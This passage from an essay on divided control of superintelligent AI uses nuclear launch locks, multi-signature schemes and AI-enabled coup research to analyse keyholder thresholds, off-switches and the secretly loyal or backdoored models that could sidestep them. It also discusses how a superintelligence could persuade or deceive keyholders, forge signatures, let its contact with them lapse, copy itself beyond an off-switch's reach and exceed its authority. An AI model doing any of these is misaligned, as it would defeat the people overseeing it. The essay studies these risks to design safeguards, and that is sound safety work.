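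Locks could be worse than no locks if one state discovered how to disable the rules on its own chips and then refused to sign any update that would fix the flaw. That state could do as it liked while the locks still restricted all its rivals. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility could make binding rules unacceptable to major powers, and they lean toward chips that only prove what their owners have done. If one state then cheated, the others could respond at once. This approach makes sense for an agreement between rivals, but it offers less protection against a leader who needs only a few days of unrestricted use.

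### Coups that need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a leader could get around divided control without breaking any lock. The head of an AI company first replaces employees with AI systems that obey no one else. These systems build a new generation that is secretly loyal to the same person, and that generation builds the next. Eventually the armed forces buy AI systems that pass every test and behave properly until the company head gives an order.

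Davidson and colleagues thought in April 2025 that this would be very hard to do unnoticed with the technology of the time, because many people would have had to help. They worry that automated research would make their help unnecessary. Researchers have built models that hide their goals until a certain condition is met, but only as demonstrations.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson argues that 10 percent of military systems being loyal to a plotter could be enough for a coup if the other 90 percent were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. He draws on research into past coups, which often succeeded because a small force convinced everyone else that it had already won. A rule that makes an AI stand aside when it is unsure who is in charge could therefore help whoever moves first, even though the rule seems cautious.

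Forethought's proposals borrow a good deal from older forms of divided control. Different teams would handle different stages of a model's development, and several people would review the code. As soon as training ended, the developer would record a digital fingerprint of the weights in several safe places. Comparing fingerprints would reveal any later change to the weights, but not a loyalty that someone had added during training. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure the suppliers did not all use the same AI to design it.

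For orders to autonomous weapons, Davidson and colleagues suggest two arrangements. Many officers could each command a small group of weapons, so that a general would still need their cooperation. Or several officials could have to approve each order to a large group of weapons, with more approvals for bigger changes of plan and perhaps a court that could veto the order. Commanding through many officers keeps more of the protection the Soviet Union had in 1991, when officers' restraint held back the coup plotters. A panel of approvers is faster, but it leaves perhaps five people who might refuse an order, instead of thousands.

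They also want several bodies to have access to the most powerful systems, including legislators of different parties and independent auditors. If only one group has a system that is excellent at hacking or political strategy, nobody else can tell what it is doing. But giving everyone access would let terrorists use the system too, so the number of users, like the number of keyholders for a safe, has to be more than one but limited.

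One objection is that a leader strong enough to stage a coup could remove these safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues reply that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and that a leader has no authority to remove some of the safeguards. For example, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service alone. The point about opportunity is persuasive, since many of the thieves in earlier cases exploited lapses they had not created. But terms of service seem a weak barrier to a government that can threaten the supplier or take it over.

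### Why a superintelligence is unlike a warhead

Unlike a warhead, a superintelligence could talk to everyone who holds its keys, and it might know each person's debts, fears and principles better than their colleagues did. It could offer one keyholder a moral argument and another a cure for a sick child. It could also get an order approved by persuading the keyholders that approving it was right, without corrupting anyone in the usual sense.

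A superintelligence would probably also supply the keyholders' information. Bybit's deceived signers could at least have checked the transaction on another device. People who ask a superintelligence whether a new virus is dangerous, or whether a rival state is about to attack, may have no other source nearly as good. Seven keyholders with unrelated employers would still be exposed to a common-cause failure if the same AI advised them all.

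The locks themselves would be weaker against a superintelligence than against the thieves that PALs had to keep out, who were at most as clever as the designers. AI models had found flaws in cryptography by late 2026, and a superintelligence would presumably find more. It could not learn a secret from too few of Shamir's shares, but it could look for mistakes in the devices that store the shares, or forge the signatures that prove who sent a message.

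Finally, AI could replace the crew, which a warhead cannot do. Major Hering could ask whether a launch order was sane because the Air Force needed someone to turn the key. If AI systems carry out the orders, nobody will be in that position unless the designers deliberately keep a role for a person.

### Checks that fail together

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that institutions depend on the people who govern and the people who supervise them having roughly similar minds, a condition so familiar that nobody has had to state it. He uses central banks as an example. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor and, if they dislike the answers, replace the governor when the term ends, so each check can work when another is weak.

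Rost then imagines a superintelligence with limited, legally defined authority. Its supervisors could judge its explanations only if they understood them, punish poor performance only if they recognized it, and contest a decision only if they knew what was wrong with it. All three checks require supervisors who can evaluate the AI for themselves, so an extreme gap in ability would make the checks fail together, which is a common-cause failure in the terms used for keyholders.

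Rost's argument is philosophical, and he tests it on a hypothetical case rather than on data. He assumes a single AI that at least tries to do its job. Several superintelligences with different goals might check one another, which could make the system less likely to fail all at once. He also distinguishes hidden reasoning from reasoning that no human could follow. Better tools may reveal hidden reasoning, and supervisors would then regain much of their independence.

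His main point still seems right. People can do some checks without understanding the AI at all, such as counting signatures, inspecting a seal, or seeing whether a data center is drawing electricity. An arrangement that relies on such checks should therefore degrade more slowly than one in which a committee has to decide whether the AI's plan is wise.

Rost also expects the AI's authority to grow. Legislatures would see it succeed at one task and reasonably give it another. In a crisis it might exceed its authority, and people would approve afterward because the intervention had worked. After many such decisions, keyholders could still have the legal right to stop the AI but no longer dare to.

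### How a faithful AI could strengthen the locks

A faithful AI could be the best guard divided control has had, though the discussion so far has treated AI only as a threat. Before acting on an order, it could ask each keyholder separately what they thought they were approving, which would have exposed the deception at Bybit. It could notice that two keyholders had received money from the same source, or that one sounded frightened. Unlike the guards at Y-12, it would not start ignoring alarms because most were false.

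An AI could also refuse a reckless order from the top, which nuclear forces have no dependable way to stop. It could apply one clear rule, such as requiring the consent of four named officials, and would have no career to risk by refusing. Forethought suggests that AI systems should also alert independent bodies if someone asks them for help with a coup.

If an AI stopped 90 percent of the improper orders that got past the keyholders, it would cut the risk to a tenth. It could do this only if it made different mistakes from the people. Adding copies of the same AI would achieve little, because a trick that fooled one would probably fool them all, so all the copies together should count as one keyholder.

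The harder problem is deciding what makes an order improper. Forethought asks what an AI should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. If it obeys the president, it may be helping with a coup, but if it refuses too readily, its developer has in effect given it a veto over an elected government. Leaders could also use one AI to write justifications that another would accept.

Whoever trains the AI decides how it will answer such questions. A group that could change its training would not need to forge an order, since it could redefine which orders were proper. Changing a guardian's training or standing instructions should therefore require a higher threshold than giving it an order, with a long delay and public notice before any change takes effect. A long delay is practical because these changes are rarely urgent, whereas some orders may have to go out in minutes.

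### Locks that only an obedient AI respects

A bomb cannot operate without regard to its PAL, so whoever controls the lock controls the bomb. A superintelligence might be able to act without authorization even if a rule required five signatures on every order. The AI can learn from the signatures what its principals want, and the rule keeps any one of them from commanding it alone, but it restrains the AI only if the AI follows it.

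Rost sees three ways a superintelligence might accept limits it could otherwise escape, and finds a difficulty with each. Its developers might succeed in making it value the limits, but then they would already have solved the problem of making AI do what people intend. They might build it so that escape was impossible, but nobody has shown how to do that for such a capable system. Or it might not be capable enough to escape, but then it would not be the kind of AI the argument is about. He leaves open a fourth possibility, that it would decide for itself that keeping people's trust was worthwhile. That would be welcome, but people would then be relying on its judgment rather than on the limits.

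Divided control is therefore a second task, which becomes useful once engineers can build an AI that reliably obeys. Requiring five signatures on an order gives a false sense of security until then, but afterwards it determines who may command the AI.

Physical controls depend less on the AI's obedience. Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch that does not run through the AI's own neural network. The threshold for using an off-switch should be lower than the one for giving orders. Suppose seven people hold keys to a guardian's off-switch, and when it needs stopping, each independently has a 50 percent chance of being fooled into thinking all is well. If any one of them can stop it, the chance that it isn't stopped is 0.8 percent. That chance rises to 6 percent if two must agree and 23 percent if three must.

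The low threshold makes wrongful shutdowns more likely. If each keyholder has a 5 percent chance each year of using the switch without good reason, a one-of-seven rule would shut down the guardian wrongly in 30 percent of years, compared with 4 percent for two of seven. Two of seven looks like a reasonable compromise if restarting the guardian is quick and safe. These figures hold only if the keyholders are fooled independently, and one AI talking to all seven could fool them together. A superintelligence that expected someone to use the switch might also copy itself to computers that the switch did not control.

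### When the keyholders cannot be found

A guardian superintelligence would matter most in a disaster, which is also when its keyholders would be hardest to reach. Suppose it needs approval from five of seven people for any drastic action. If each has a 10 percent chance of being out of reach on an ordinary day, the guardian will be unable to get approval 2.6 percent of the time. If a war or an epidemic raises each person's chance to 40 percent, that figure will rise to 58 percent.

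Hardware locks could also cause the same problem. If the guardian ran on chips whose permissions expired every three months, it could shut down if the approving states quarrelled and failed to renew them. Any state able to block a renewal could threaten to do so, and the threat would be most effective while the other states depended on the guardian for protection.

The designers have to decide in advance what a guardian does when nobody can give it orders. If it does nothing, an enemy can disarm it by killing or isolating three of the seven keyholders. If it may act on its own judgment, the same attack can free it from control. The Soviet fallback had this weakness, since cutting the president's telephone line could help trigger it. A superintelligence that wanted more freedom would also have a reason to let its contact with the keyholders fail.

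Naming deputies in different countries would make both attacks harder, although each deputy is another person to corrupt. The principals could also approve a short list of reversible emergency actions in advance. A guardian might be allowed to warn the public, isolate infected computers or manufacture a vaccine, but not to use force or change who holds the keys. Each permission would end after a few days unless enough keyholders renewed it.

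Such a list would not cover every disaster. An attack that only immediate force could stop would succeed if the keyholders could not be reached. Britain faced a similar choice with its submarines and trusted the crews, partly because the damage a crew could do by firing wrongly was limited to what one submarine's missiles could cause. The damage from a guardian free to use force might have no such limit, so there is good reason to accept more risk of lock-out than a nuclear force would.
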